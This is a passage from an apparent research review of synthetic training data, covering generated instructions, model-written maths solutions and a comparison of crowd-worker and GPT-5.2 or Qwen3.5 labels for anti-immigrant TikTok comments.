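Simple and complex generated pairs both helped on the easier tests. On the harder ones, simple pairs hurt all three models, while complex pairs helped two. Even so, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did better on the harder tests without fine-tuning. The study did not include a hypothesis-only test, so complex pairs may have helped because they were more demanding or more varied rather than because they had weaker shortcuts.

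The complex pairs had more wrong labels, 12% against 4% in samples of 50. To limit these errors, the team had the model label each generated pair eight times and kept only the pairs that got the same label every time. When GPT-4o-mini was trained on complex pairs, this filtering raised its score on the harder tests by 2.3 points.

Varied synthetic data can also help without human labelling of the new items. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, generated 684,929 pairs in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. On 11 outside tests of factual consistency, a small model trained on these pairs beat one trained on the best of the existing datasets, which included WANLI, by about 7% on average. For a much larger model, the lead was about 2%. Prompting alone had produced poor pairs, so the team first used MultiNLI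 to tune the model that wrote the hypotheses. The method therefore still depended on crowd-written data, and the model could have learned the crowd workers' habits from it.

Human labelling does not remove shortcuts by itself either. A worker who sees GPT-4's swimmers next to a premise about hikers will correctly mark a contradiction, but the mention of swimmers will still be a clue to the label. A team can catch this with little effort by generating a few thousand items, training a small classifier on the hypotheses alone, and changing the prompt if the classifier does much better than guessing. For reading comprehension, the team can train on the questions without their passages.

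## Instructions and worked solutions: where generated data has matched or beaten human data

Items written entirely by a model have usually trained a weaker student model than the same number of human-written items. The partial exceptions are instructions, which teach a student to carry out whatever task a user describes, and worked solutions to maths and logic problems. In both cases, generated data has matched or beaten human data of equal size. With worked solutions, most of the gain seems to come from the answers, because models write out reasoning that the original datasets give briefly or not at all. Students also seem to learn more easily from text that resembles their own output.

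### Writing instructions from 15 examples

An instruction-tuning example has an instruction, usually an input, and an output. The instruction might ask for a one-sentence summary, with an article as the input. Super-Natural Instructions, a large human-made collection, reuses instructions that researchers wrote for crowd workers when they built earlier datasets. For *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) instead had a model write everything, including the tasks.

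The teacher model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Each prompt contained three items, headed "Example 1" to "Example 3", and ended with the heading "Example 4", under which the model wrote a new one. Each item had an instruction, an input and any limits on the answer, such as having to be "True" or "False", but no output, which the model wrote in a separate step. The team sampled words fairly freely for instructions and inputs, to get variety, but took the most likely word each time for outputs, to avoid mistakes.

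People supplied only 15 examples for the whole dataset, in five sets of three, which was about an hour of work. After removing duplicates and incomplete items, the team had 68,478 items and trained on 64,000 of them. They then had a model rephrase each instruction in two looser ways. Combining these versions with all the inputs for the same instruction gave 240,670 items.

A sample of 200 items contained 117 different tasks, and the inputs were less alike than those in Super-Natural Instructions. The texts that models wrote for classifiers were repetitive, perhaps because those prompts asked for another text with the same label instead of a new task each time. Honovich and colleagues argue that crowd workers, who tend to fall back on habits, would struggle to invent so many tasks.

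### Scores against human instructions

The student was T5-LM, a model with 11 billion parameters. For comparison, the team trained another copy in the same way on 64,000 items from Super-Natural Instructions.

| Test | No instruction tuning | 64,000 human items | 64,000 generated items | 240,670 items, with rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions (word overlap with the reference) | 24.3 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
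| Six tasks, mostly inference (T0) | 40.2 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| Difficult tasks, original format (BIG-bench Hard) | 0.0 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| The same tasks as questions | 0.7 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Very simple language tasks (LMentry) | 20.6 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

When the two datasets were the same size, the generated items did better on three tests and about equally well on one. The human items did better on the test from their own collection, as human data often does. Honovich and colleagues highlight gains of 18 points on BIG-bench Hard and 16 on LMentry, but there they compared 240,670 generated items with 64,000 human ones. With equal numbers of items, the gains were 5.8 and 7.4 points.

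The rephrasings improved LMentry scores even when the number of items stayed the same, so a wider range of formats was useful in itself. But a model could rephrase human instructions just as easily, and the team did not test that. A much larger set of human-curated data still gave better results. FLAN-T5, a version of the student's base model trained on 14 million items, scored 52.2 on LMentry and about 40 on both versions of BIG-bench Hard.

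### What each doubling adds

The team also trained students on subsets of 250 to 64,000 items. Scores rose in a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of items, n:

score = a + b log₂ n

Each doubling of the number of items adds the same amount, b, to the score, as on the curve that Ashok and May later fitted to question-answering scores. Suppose a student scores 26 with 250 items and b is 2. It then scores 28 with 500 items, 30 with 1,000 and, after eight doublings, 42 with 64,000. Gaining two points takes 250 extra items at the first doubling and 32,000 at the last.

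Honovich and colleagues estimated that each generated item cost 2 cents, so the first doubling in this example costs $5 and the last $640. Gaining another ten points would take five more doublings, or about two million items, and cost nearly $40,000. The team suggests that simply generating more items would keep improving the student, but these figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, as Ashok and May's were for FairytaleQA.

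The formula also converts a price difference into points. If items from one source cost 1/r as much as items from another, the same budget buys r times as many, which adds b log₂ r points if both sources have the same slope. Honovich and colleagues assumed that a human item costs 50 cents, 25 times as much as a generated one, so the same budget buys about 4.6 more doublings of generated data. Generated items trailed by 2.1 points at matched size on the Super-Natural Instructions test, so they would win at matched cost if each doubling added more than 0.45 points. The team's comparison by cost did favour the generated items on this test. The 50-cent figure is the low end of another project's estimate and excludes the cost of designing the tasks.

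### Why flawed items still helped

Honovich and colleagues checked 200 generated items and found 113 (56.5%) fully correct. Of the rest, 43 had a wrong output, 35 had an input that did not fit the instruction, and 9 had an instruction that made no sense.

A flawed item can still teach a student to read an instruction and give the kind of answer it asks for. One instruction was supposed to come with a list of countries and their capitals, along with clues to which country was meant, but the input contained only a clue about a capital on two continents. The output was "Istanbul, Turkey". Istanbul does lie on two continents, although Turkey's capital is Ankara. The checkers marked the item as incorrect because the list was missing. The mistakes were also spread over many tasks, so most probably formed no pattern the student could learn. The team did not train a student on correct items alone,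 so it is unclear how much the mistakes reduced performance.

A consistent mistake did far more damage. In a smaller test with 2,000 items, the student scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 generated everything. It scored 44.2 when the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, generated the instructions and inputs, and only 4.1 when GPT-3 generated the outputs too. GPT-3's outputs often started with the right answer but then kept going, and the student presumably learned to do the same.

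The choice of examples in the prompt also mattered. Five sets of three examples were tested. Four gave scores between 46.0 and 46.9, and the fifth gave 41.9. Only one example in the fifth set limited the possible answers, and about two thirds of the items generated from that set had no such limits. Mixing items from all five sets gave 46.1, no better than most sets alone. A team should therefore try several sets of examples on a small scale before generating the full dataset.

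In the version they published in 2023, Honovich and colleagues remark that inventing varied tasks is the hard part and that crowd workers can often write the outputs far more easily. In maths and logic, however, good questions are easier to find than well-explained answers.

### New answers to old questions

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, separated the effect of new answers from that of new questions. For each of four tasks, they trained student models on three different sets of 1,000 items: original questions with their original answers, original questions with answers from a teacher model, and new questions and answers from the teacher. GPT-4o was the main teacher, and o3-mini wrote the new puzzles for Game of 24.

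Replacing only the answers greatly improved the students. Students trained on new questions and answers also did far better than those trained on the original items in all four tasks. Game of 24 was the only task where they scored slightly lower than students trained on the original questions with new answers.

The table gives the students' scores in a later experiment with larger generated sets, along with the teachers' own scores.

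| Task | Original answers | Generated items | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Short written solutions | 10,000 | 80.6% | 94.9% |
| Easier competition maths (Math1-3) | Written solutions | 10,000 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Logic puzzles (ProntoQA) | True or false | 8,000 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Game of 24 | One-line equations | 6,000 | 85.0% | 22.6% |

To build these sets, the team repeatedly picked the questions that the student model answered with the least certainty and used the teacher model to generate similar ones. With randomly picked questions, they needed 33% to 100% more items to reach the same score. On GSM8K, an earlier project brought the same student model to 80.2% with 1.8 million generated items, 180 times as many as this team used.

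In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. The student model became far better at it than its teacher because the teacher could create training examples without solving new puzzles. It started from a solved puzzle, such as 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24, and replaced the first two numbers with a and b. Since a × b must equal 104, it could choose 26 and 4, which gives a new puzzle with the solution 26 × 4 − 10 × 8 = 24. The team checked that each new equation made 24.

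Kessler and colleagues attribute the lower score with new questions to the lower quality of some of those questions. One possible reason is that the game normally uses numbers from 1 to 13, while this method can produce numbers such as 26. The student would then have practised partly on puzzles unlike those in the test.

*Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for Fine-Tuning LLMs* offers a rule for choosing between the two methods. New answers to existing questions work best when a team can make few requests to the teacher relative to the number of questions it has. New questions work better when it can make more requests, probably because a student learns less from a tenth solution to the same problem than from a first solution to another one.

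### What the written steps add

Kessler and colleagues attribute the benefit of new answers to better formatting and to reasoning written out step by step. For the numbers 4, 4, 6 and 8, an answer in the original style is (6 − 4) × (4 + 8) = 24. A step-by-step answer is 4 + 8 = 12, then 6 − 4 = 2, then 2 × 12 = 24, with the remaining numbers listed after each step.

The steps help because a language model writes one token at a time and can use everything it has already written. A student model trained on bare equations has to choose the first number before writing out any reasoning. With steps, it can learn a series of simple operations and use the result of each in the next. An answer of "true" or "false" is even less informative, since the student can guess it correctly half the time.

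People could have written better answers than these. ProntoQA has no human writers, because a program generated its questions, and neither its original answers nor those of Game of 24 include reasoning. Only the two maths datasets have human solutions, and these are short. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they average 52 words in GSM8K and 90 in MATH, the collection that includes Math1-3. The experiment therefore shows that a teacher model can improve on a dataset's existing answers. A fairer test of human ability would pay people to explain every step.

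### Longer answers or machine-written ones

If length were the only advantage of generated solutions, human solutions of the same length should work as well. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested several kinds of answer to the same questions. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B after training on 1,000 items from GSM8K or the algebra part of MATH.

| Answers used for training | GSM8K | Algebra | Average length in algebra |
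|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.3% | 18.5% | – |
| Human solutions | 43.4% | 20.6% | 162 tokens |
| Human solutions expanded by GPT-4 | 50.6% | 22.3% | 484 tokens |
| GPT-4, asked for step-by-step solutions | 57.4% | 23.9% | 452 tokens |
| GPT-4, asked only to answer | 59.7% | 30.2% | 329 tokens |

Length may explain part of the advantage of GPT-4's solutions, since its ordinary algebra solutions were twice as long as the human ones, though the longest answers were not the best. On GSM8K, expanding the human solutions gained 7.2 points, less than half of the 16.3 points gained by using GPT-4's solutions.

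Ren and colleagues argue that the student also benefits from familiar text. They measure this by perplexity, which is low when the student already considers the words of an answer likely:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the student gives to each token of the answer. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of one tenth, it is 10. Before training, students had lower perplexity on model-written answers, even those written by a different model, than on human ones. Students may therefore have to change their style less to learn from model-written answers.

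*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea more directly by having a model paraphrase human solutions. Models trained on the paraphrases did better than models trained on the originals, which suggests that the wording matters as well as the reasoning. Training on the human solutions in MATH brought Gemma 2 2B to only 17% and Llama 3.1 8B to only 19%, the same scores they got without training when shown four examples in the prompt. Training on generated solutions brought both to 23%. These are the highest test scores reached during training, so they somewhat overstate performance.

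Machine-written answers were not always better training data than human ones. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 13B scored 36.0% on GSM8K after training on human algebra solutions, compared with 35.0% after training on GPT-4's and 31.7% after training on Claude's. Generated answers generally helped Llama 2 less than they helped Mistral. GPT-4's solutions raised Llama 2's score on algebra only from 12.6% to 15.0%.

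### Solutions that reach the wrong answer

Chandra and colleagues found that student models learned more on MATH from model-written solutions with wrong final answers than from correct human ones. A solution can contain many valid steps before it goes wrong, so a filter that checks only the final answer discards useful material. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a similar result for long solutions to 3,000 maths problems. Student models trained on 25,778 incorrect solutions did almost as well as those trained on 22,222 correct ones, including on science and programming tests.

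Correctness matters more in some tasks. On Countdown, a number game like Game of 24 but with a varying target, Chandra and colleagues' three student models got 34% to 38% right after training on correct solutions but only 16% to 21% after training on incorrect ones. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found that incorrect solutions did harm on easy problems. Mixing them with correct ones raised accuracy on the harder problems of a 2024 maths contest by 1.66 points, but the contest has only 30 problems in total, so this gain could easily be chance.

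A student can also give right answers without learning to write valid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shuffled a tenth of the tokens in parts of the training solutions. The students' answers remained nearly as accurate, but none of their written reasoning passed a validity check. A team whose users will read the reasoning therefore has to check the steps as well as the answers.

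### CHIMERA and much longer solutions

CHIMERA is a set of 9,225 problems in eight subjects, about half of them in mathematics. GPT-5 listed topics and wrote problems at doctoral level, and the team kept a problem only if both GPT-5 and o4-mini approved it and its answer. Qwen3-235B then wrote the solutions, which average 11,121 words. They total about 100 million words, far more than a team could reasonably pay people to write. The requests for generating and checking the data cost about $2,000, not counting the computing time for Qwen.

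The student was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that had already learned to write out long reasoning. The table shows its scores averaged over seven difficult tests, mostly in maths and science.

| Additional training data | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.9 |
| OpenThoughts | 113,957 | 41.2 |
| OpenScience | 315,579 | 43.3 |
| DeepMath | 103,022 | 42.6 |
| OpenThoughts problems with new solutions from Qwen3-235B | Same as CHIMERA | 63.5 |
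| CHIMERA, fine-tuning only | Up to 9,225 | 64.8 |
| CHIMERA, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Up to 9,225 | 66.0 |

In a controlled comparison, Zhu, Feng and colleagues trained one student model on CHIMERA and another on the OpenThoughts problems with new solutions. The same model wrote the solutions to both sets, so only the problems differ. The team reports an average lead of 2.5 points for the CHIMERA student and states that both students were trained in the same way. But the CHIMERA scores they use are identical to those after reinforcement learning, a further stage in which the student practises and gets rewards for correct answers. If the other student had only fine-tuning, the like-for-like lead is 1.3 points, and the CHIMERA student is behind on two of the seven tests. The comparison also has no human baseline, because the team classes OpenThoughts as synthetic too.

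The three larger generated datasets made the student much worse. Zhu, Feng and colleagues suggest that the problems in these datasets were too easy, since the untrained student already solved about 88% of those they sampled from OpenScience and DeepMath, but only 37.5% of CHIMERA's. Difficulty does not explain the OpenThoughts results very well. Training on the full dataset lowered the student's average by about 21 points, while training on a sample of its problems with new solutions raised it by 1.6. The sample was also much smaller, but the new solutions probably mattered more than the difficulty of the problems.

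Zhu, Feng and colleagues compared the quality of their problems with that of human ones, but used only models as judges. The judges, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked sets of three problems: one by GPT-5, one by Gemini 3 Pro and one from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by human experts. First place earned three points and last place one. GPT-5's problems averaged 2.67 and 2.53 under the two judges, and the human problems 1.14 and 1.30. These ratings are weak evidence that the generated problems were better, partly because GPT-5's problems came from the CHIMERA training set, where o4-mini had already approved every one.

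## Labelling hostile TikTok comments: crowd workers against GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained classifiers to find comments hostile to immigrants under TikTok videos from German political parties. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compares training labels from crowd workers with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from Qwen3.5, an open model. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that model-generated data worked poorly for subjective tasks, but in their study the model also wrote the texts, whereas this one uses much newer models to label real comments.

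When the training sets were the same size, GPT-5.2's labels trained classifiers about as well as human labels did. With six and a half times as many labels, the GPT-5.2 set produced better results for three of the four classifiers and cost about a tenth as much as the human set. But classifiers trained on machine labels were more often confident when they were wrong, and both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 marked far more comments about border controls as hostile than the crowd workers did.

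### The comments and the two questions

The team collected 467,660 comments from the official accounts of six parties, covering January 2024 to September 2025. Removing duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages left 277,902. Llama 3.3 70B then picked out the 25,974 that seemed to be about immigration.

The difficulty lies in separating hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. In a first trial, ten workers on Prolific read written guidelines and answered a single question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant. They hardly agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.175. The team therefore split the decision into two yes-or-no questions:

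1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these people negatively, for instance through stereotypes, deportation rhetoric or blame for social problems?

A program labels the comment anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes. The table shows how six workers answered for four comments.

| Comment, translated or described | Refers to immigration | Negative portrayal | Label |
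|---|---|---|---|
| "But most of those who 'immigrate' don't work" | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Anti-immigrant |
| A foreigner writes of 50 years without unemployment or benefits | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Not anti-immigrant |
| "terrible, the way you do politics" | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Not anti-immigrant |
| "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Anti-immigrant |

With two questions, Krippendorff's alpha for the final label was 0.49 on the 200 comments that six workers labelled and 0.43 on the 950 that three workers labelled. Workers agreed more on whether a comment referred to immigration (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether the portrayal was negative (0.43 to 0.49). The new interface wasn't the only reason agreement improved over the trial. The team also recruited eight new workers and, after a qualification round, dropped one for failing attention checks and another for disagreeing too much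 with the rest, which raises agreement whatever the questions are.

The six remaining workers labelled 5,000 comments. Of these, 1,200 became the gold set, where each comment got three to six judgements and the majority vote decided its label. The other 3,800 were for training and got one judgement each. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled the whole pool of 25,974 comments. Their prompt contained the workers' guidelines, and they answered the same two questions, giving a one-sentence reason for each answer.

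### Matched size and full scale

The four student models are small BERT-style models with 110 to 278 million parameters. Three were pretrained on German, and xlm-r-base on 100 languages. Hakimi and colleagues trained each student ten times on each set of labels, with different random seeds. They used 15% of the gold set to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 1,020 or so comments. The table gives average macro-F1. The large sets contain the whole pool except the gold comments and about 0.5% on which Qwen3.5 reached its token limit before answering.

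| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Nearly 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

At matched size, GPT-5.2's labels came within half a point of human labels on three students and led by 3.4 points on ModernGBERT. With the whole pool, they led by 2.4 to 4.5 points on three students but trailed by 2.2 on german-bert, for an average lead of 1.9 points. That lead is small for a test set with only about 220 hostile comments. Averaging over ten training runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in the selection of test comments.

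The german-bert student oddly did worse with 24,774 labels than with 3,800 from the same teacher, which may be due to a single failed run. Across all 40 runs on the large GPT-5.2 set, the standard deviation was 5.3 points, compared with 1.8 for Qwen3.5. A student that marks every comment as harmless would score about 0.44 on this test. If one of the ten german-bert runs did this, the other nine averaged about 0.749, above the human-label score, and the standard deviation over the 40 runs would be close to the reported 5.3 points. The published averages can't confirm this, but anyone with the individual scores could check it. A team training its own model would notice such a run on its development data and repeat it.

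Qwen3.5's labels were weaker. At matched size, all four students scored lower with them than with human labels, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With the whole pool labelled by Qwen3.5, two students scored higher than with human labels and two scored lower, for an average gain of 0.4 points. These whole-pool scores are better described as parity, although the abstract of *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* states that labelling at scale with either model outperforms human labels.

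Having more labels made up for their lower quality. Qwen3.5's labels matched the gold labels on 80.3% of the gold comments, and GPT-5.2's matched on 84.4%. Training on the whole pool instead of 3,800 labels raised the students' average by 2.5 points with Qwen3.5 and by 1.1 points with GPT-5.2. At least some of Qwen3.5's mistakes must therefore have been random errors, which more data can outweigh.

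### What the labels cost

Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the 3,800 human training labels at $316. GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool for $28, about a tenth of a cent per comment. At that price, $316 would pay for more labels than the cleaned collection had comments. Running Qwen3.5 would have cost about $73 on rented hardware. The human study took several weeks from set-up to the last label, while GPT-5.2 finished within hours.

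The $316 figure overstates the cost of the training labels, because the team divided the full $416 bill evenly over 5,000 comments, although the gold comments needed several judgements each. The workers made 8,150 judgements at about 5.1 cents each. At that rate, the training labels cost about $194 and the gold set $222. A team that gets its training labels from GPT-5.2 still has to pay for the gold set, so its total bill falls from $416 to about $250, a saving of 40%. The saving grows with the size of the training set, because the gold set doesn't have to grow with it.

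A comparison at similar cost favours GPT-5.2 more clearly. The team tried active learning, in which people repeatedly label the comments where the student model's predictions are least certain. After 530 human labels, which cost $44 by the team's calculation, the four students scored between 0.703 and 0.714. Every student scored higher when trained on the large GPT-5.2 set.

Active learning barely helped. Averaged over the rounds of labelling, choosing uncertain comments instead of random ones raised the German student models' macro-F1 by 1.0 to 2.6 points and lowered xlm-r-base's by 0.7. Llama had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, so random selection worked reasonably well. With up to 530 randomly chosen comments, GPT-5.2's labels gave slightly better averages than the workers' labels on all four student models.

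### One question or two

GPT-5.2 also did worse with the single question. It marked 30.2% of the pool as anti-immigrant when asked directly for the label, compared with 21.8% when it answered two questions. Its agreement with the gold set fell from 84.4% to 77.3%, almost entirely because it flagged more harmless comments.

| GPT-5.2's labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
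|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800, one question | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.703 |
| 3,800, two questions | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774, one question | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.742 |
| 24,774, two questions | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

With 3,800 labels, the two-question prompt raised the students' scores by 2 to 5 points, and without it they scored lower than students trained on human labels. With the whole pool, the two prompts performed almost equally well. Even the single-question labels then gave better results than human labels for three students, and came within 0.1 points of them for german-bert. The abstract's claim that only the two-question prompt makes machine labels better than human ones therefore holds when the two label sets are the same size, but not when the whole pool is used.

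Part of the recovery at scale probably came from the human-labelled development comments. A student gives each comment a probability of being anti-immigrant, and the team used the development comments to choose the cut-off above which a comment is flagged. The best cut-off was 0.55 to 0.65 for students trained on single-question labels and 0.47 to 0.56 for those trained on two-question labels. A higher cut-off reduces over-flagging, so about 180 careful labels can correct some of the errors caused by a poor prompt.

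The two prompts differ in their definitions as well as in the number of questions. The single-question prompt counts hostility or opposition towards "immigration policies" as anti-immigrant, while the two-question prompt asks whether immigrants themselves are shown in a bad light. GPT-5.2 was therefore partly following a broader definition when it over-flagged. To isolate the effect of splitting the question, the team would have had to keep the definition the same. Other teams can avoid the problem by giving the model exactly the same guidelines as their human annotators.

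Letting Qwen3.5 reason at length made no such difference. Students trained on its labels scored within a point of each other whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first, although doing so increased the time to label the pool from 2.5 GPU-hours to 26.

### Comments about borders

To find out where people and models disagreed, Hakimi and colleagues used a program to sort the comments into 22 topics. The table shows how often each source marked comments in six of these topics as anti-immigrant. All percentages refer to comments that people had labelled.

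| Topic | Comments | Workers | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Migration policy | 221 | 48% | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| Merkel, the CDU and 2015 | 218 | 18% | 44% | 39% | 43% |
| Hostility towards individuals | 213 | 13% | 35% | 16% | 40% |
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
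| Islam | 38 | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |

The two-question prompt fixed GPT-5.2's over-flagging on welfare but did not help on border control, where every version of both models flagged at least 78% of the comments, while the workers flagged a third. One comment in this group reads "This border was protected before too". Others ask who caused the events of 2015, when large numbers of refugees arrived in Germany. Most of the anger in the disputed comments is aimed at politicians and their decisions.

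The guidelines may be partly to blame, because they list demands for stricter borders as a negative portrayal. A model that takes this literally will flag a call for border checks even if the comment contains nothing about immigrants as people, while the workers seem to have given more weight to who was being portrayed. The workers also disagreed with each other. On the 13 border comments in the gold set, their alpha was 0.06, hardly better than chance, though 13 comments are too few for a reliable figure. Nakamura and colleagues would treat such a case as a fault in the coding rules, to be fixed by revising the rules before labelling everything.

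Labellers can also flag similar shares of comments but disagree about which ones. GPT-5.2 with two questions flagged 63% of the comments on Islam and the workers flagged 66%, yet they gave the same label to only half of the comments. If each had flagged comments at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 54% (0.66 × 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.37). Many of these comments attack Muslims without mentioning immigration. Whether they count as anti-immigrant hostility depends on how one reads the first question.

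The test set contains only about 11 border comments, so leaving them out changes macro-F1 by at most 0.4 points. But the students trained on model labels did learn the bias. Their false alarms (harmless comments marked as hostile) were four to five times as common among border comments as the number of such comments would predict, compared with 2.4 times for the students trained on human labels.

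This gap could affect a platform much more than the average suggests. If border closures dominated the news and 1,000 comments on them arrived in a day, people would flag about 330 and GPT-5.2 about 820, at the rates in the table. The topic of Merkel and 2015 deserves as much attention. Its gap is smaller, but it has four times as many comments, so it accounts for more of GPT-5.2's extra flags than border control does.

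Over-flagging also occurs on other subjects. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini relabelled 7,838 texts that people had already sorted into hateful and harmless. It marked 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless.

### Confident mistakes

A student's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. The table shows the share of each student's errors made with more than 90% confidence. The students trained on machine labels used the whole pool.

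| Student | Human labels | GPT-5.2 labels | Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 7.7% | 19.6% | 29.4% |
| ModernGBERT | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| gbert-base | 8.9% | 11.3% | 38.6% |
| xlm-r-base | 2.2% | 18.3% | 21.0% |

This matters to a platform that lets the classifier decide the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to people. If moderators reviewed every comment on which ModernGBERT was less than 90% confident, 14% of its errors would go unreviewed with training on human labels, compared with 30% with training on GPT-5.2's labels. Those unreviewed errors could include the removal of harmless comments about border policy.

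Disagreement among the workers is one possible explanation. Four of six thought that the comment about criminal Ukrainians was a negative portrayal. If the training set contains many comments like it, each judged by one worker, about two thirds will be labelled "anti-immigrant". A student that learns this well will be about 67% confident in that label. A teacher model that applies one rule gives all these comments the same label, so the student becomes nearly certain. The workers' single judgements are noisy, but the student can learn from the noise which kinds of comment divide people.

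The size of the training set could also be responsible, since the machine-labelled students in this comparison were trained on six and a half times as many comments. Separating the two causes would require the same figures for students trained on 3,800 machine labels. It is also uncertain how much this harms moderation, because a more confident student sends fewer of its correct decisions to people, which leaves them more time for other comments. The fairest measure would be the number of errors moderators catch when they review a fixed number of comments.

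A team can use gold comments to scale down a student's confidence on every comment, but this doesn't change how the comments rank by confidence. If the border comments were among the student's most confident predictions, they still will be. The teacher's uncertainty is not a reliable guide either, as Lu and Smith found on manifestos. On hateful and offensive tweets, replacing the teacher's least certain labels with gold ones lowered the student's accuracy from 83.9% to 81.6%.

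Reasoning models may be worse at spotting contested cases. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason through rewards for checkable answers were better at predicting the majority's label than at predicting how many people would disagree with it. The TikTok results are consistent with this. When Qwen3.5 reasoned before labelling, students trained on its labels made 21% to 39% of their errors with over 90% confidence, slightly more than the 16% to 35% when it labelled without reasoning.

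Nakamura and colleagues suggest asking several models and sending people the texts on which they differ. If a share p of the models marks a text, their disagreement is

2p(1 − p)

which is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the political science tasks where human coders agreed most, this averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three coders gave the same label and 0.250 for texts that divided them. The method finds many doubtful cases without any human labels. It would probably miss many of the border comments, though, because GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both flagged nearly all of them. To catch an error that all the models share, people have to check a random sample of the confident decisions as well.

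### Which side the comparison favours

Each human training label came from one worker, while the gold labels were majority votes. This favours the machine labels, since a vote of three workers would have given the students cleaner data. The effect is probably small. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, simulated different ways to use 12,000 judgements on offensive posts. Their students averaged 81.5 with one judgement on each of 12,000 posts, and 82.0 with gold labels for the same posts. Three votes on each of 4,000 posts gave only 80.4, so the TikTok team was right to label more comments once each. Noise may do more harm with only 3,800 comments, but it would have to lower scores by nearly two points to cancel GPT-5.2's average lead.

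Some of the disagreement between workers was systematic. The strictest of the six marked 37% of comments as anti-immigrant and the most lenient 17.5%. Among comments on welfare, the strictest marked 65% and the other five between 18% and 33%. All six marked fewer than 8% of the comments that simply cheered for the AfD. The team spread the comments evenly, so the strictest worker labelled only about a sixth of any topic, and the other workers' labels outweighed these in training. With two workers instead of six, the student model might have learned one person's standard for labelling welfare comments. The team did not ask about the workers' political leanings, which could have influenced how strictly they labelled.

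The same six workers also produced the gold set, which favours the human labels, as it did in Pangakis and Wolken's comparison. Models trained on GPT-5.2's labels lose points whenever GPT-5.2 interprets the guidelines differently from the workers, even if its interpretation is equally defensible.

The choice of comments favours the human labels in some ways and the models in another. The team used GPT-5.2's single-question labels to select the 5,000 comments, aiming for 40% that it had flagged, up from 30.2% in the pool. People therefore labelled more hostile comments for the same money than they would have in a random sample, which favours the human labels. The test also contains an unusually large number of comments that GPT-5.2 tends to flag wrongly. Because of this selection, the share of comments flagged in the pool (21.8% for GPT-5.2 with two questions) is not comparable with the 21.7%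 in the gold set. On the same 5,000 comments, GPT-5.2 flagged 28.1% and people 22.8%. Llama's filter, however, favours the models. Any hostile comment that it failed to recognise as being about immigration, perhaps because of slang, is missing from the test and cannot be counted as a miss.

The order of the experiments gives the models another small advantage. An earlier version of the paper used only the single-question prompt and found that GPT-5.2's labels at scale roughly matched human ones. The team added the two-question prompt later, when it already knew the test results. This is a minor concern because giving the model the workers' questions was the obvious correction, but testing on a new set of gold comments would remove it.

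Moderate agreement among the workers also limits what the test can measure. They were unanimous on only 67% of the gold comments, and many of the others turned on one vote. Hakimi and colleagues therefore rescored the students with soft labels, which count a disputed comment as partly hostile. In the simpler version, if k of N workers flagged a comment, its degree of hostility is

q = (k + 1) / (N + 2)

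A comment that one of three workers flagged gets q = 2/5. If a student model flags it, the majority vote counts that as one full false alarm, while soft labels count it as 0.4 of a correct flag and 0.6 of a false alarm. A second version, the Dawid–Skene method, also estimates each worker's habits, so a flag from someone who flags everything counts for less.

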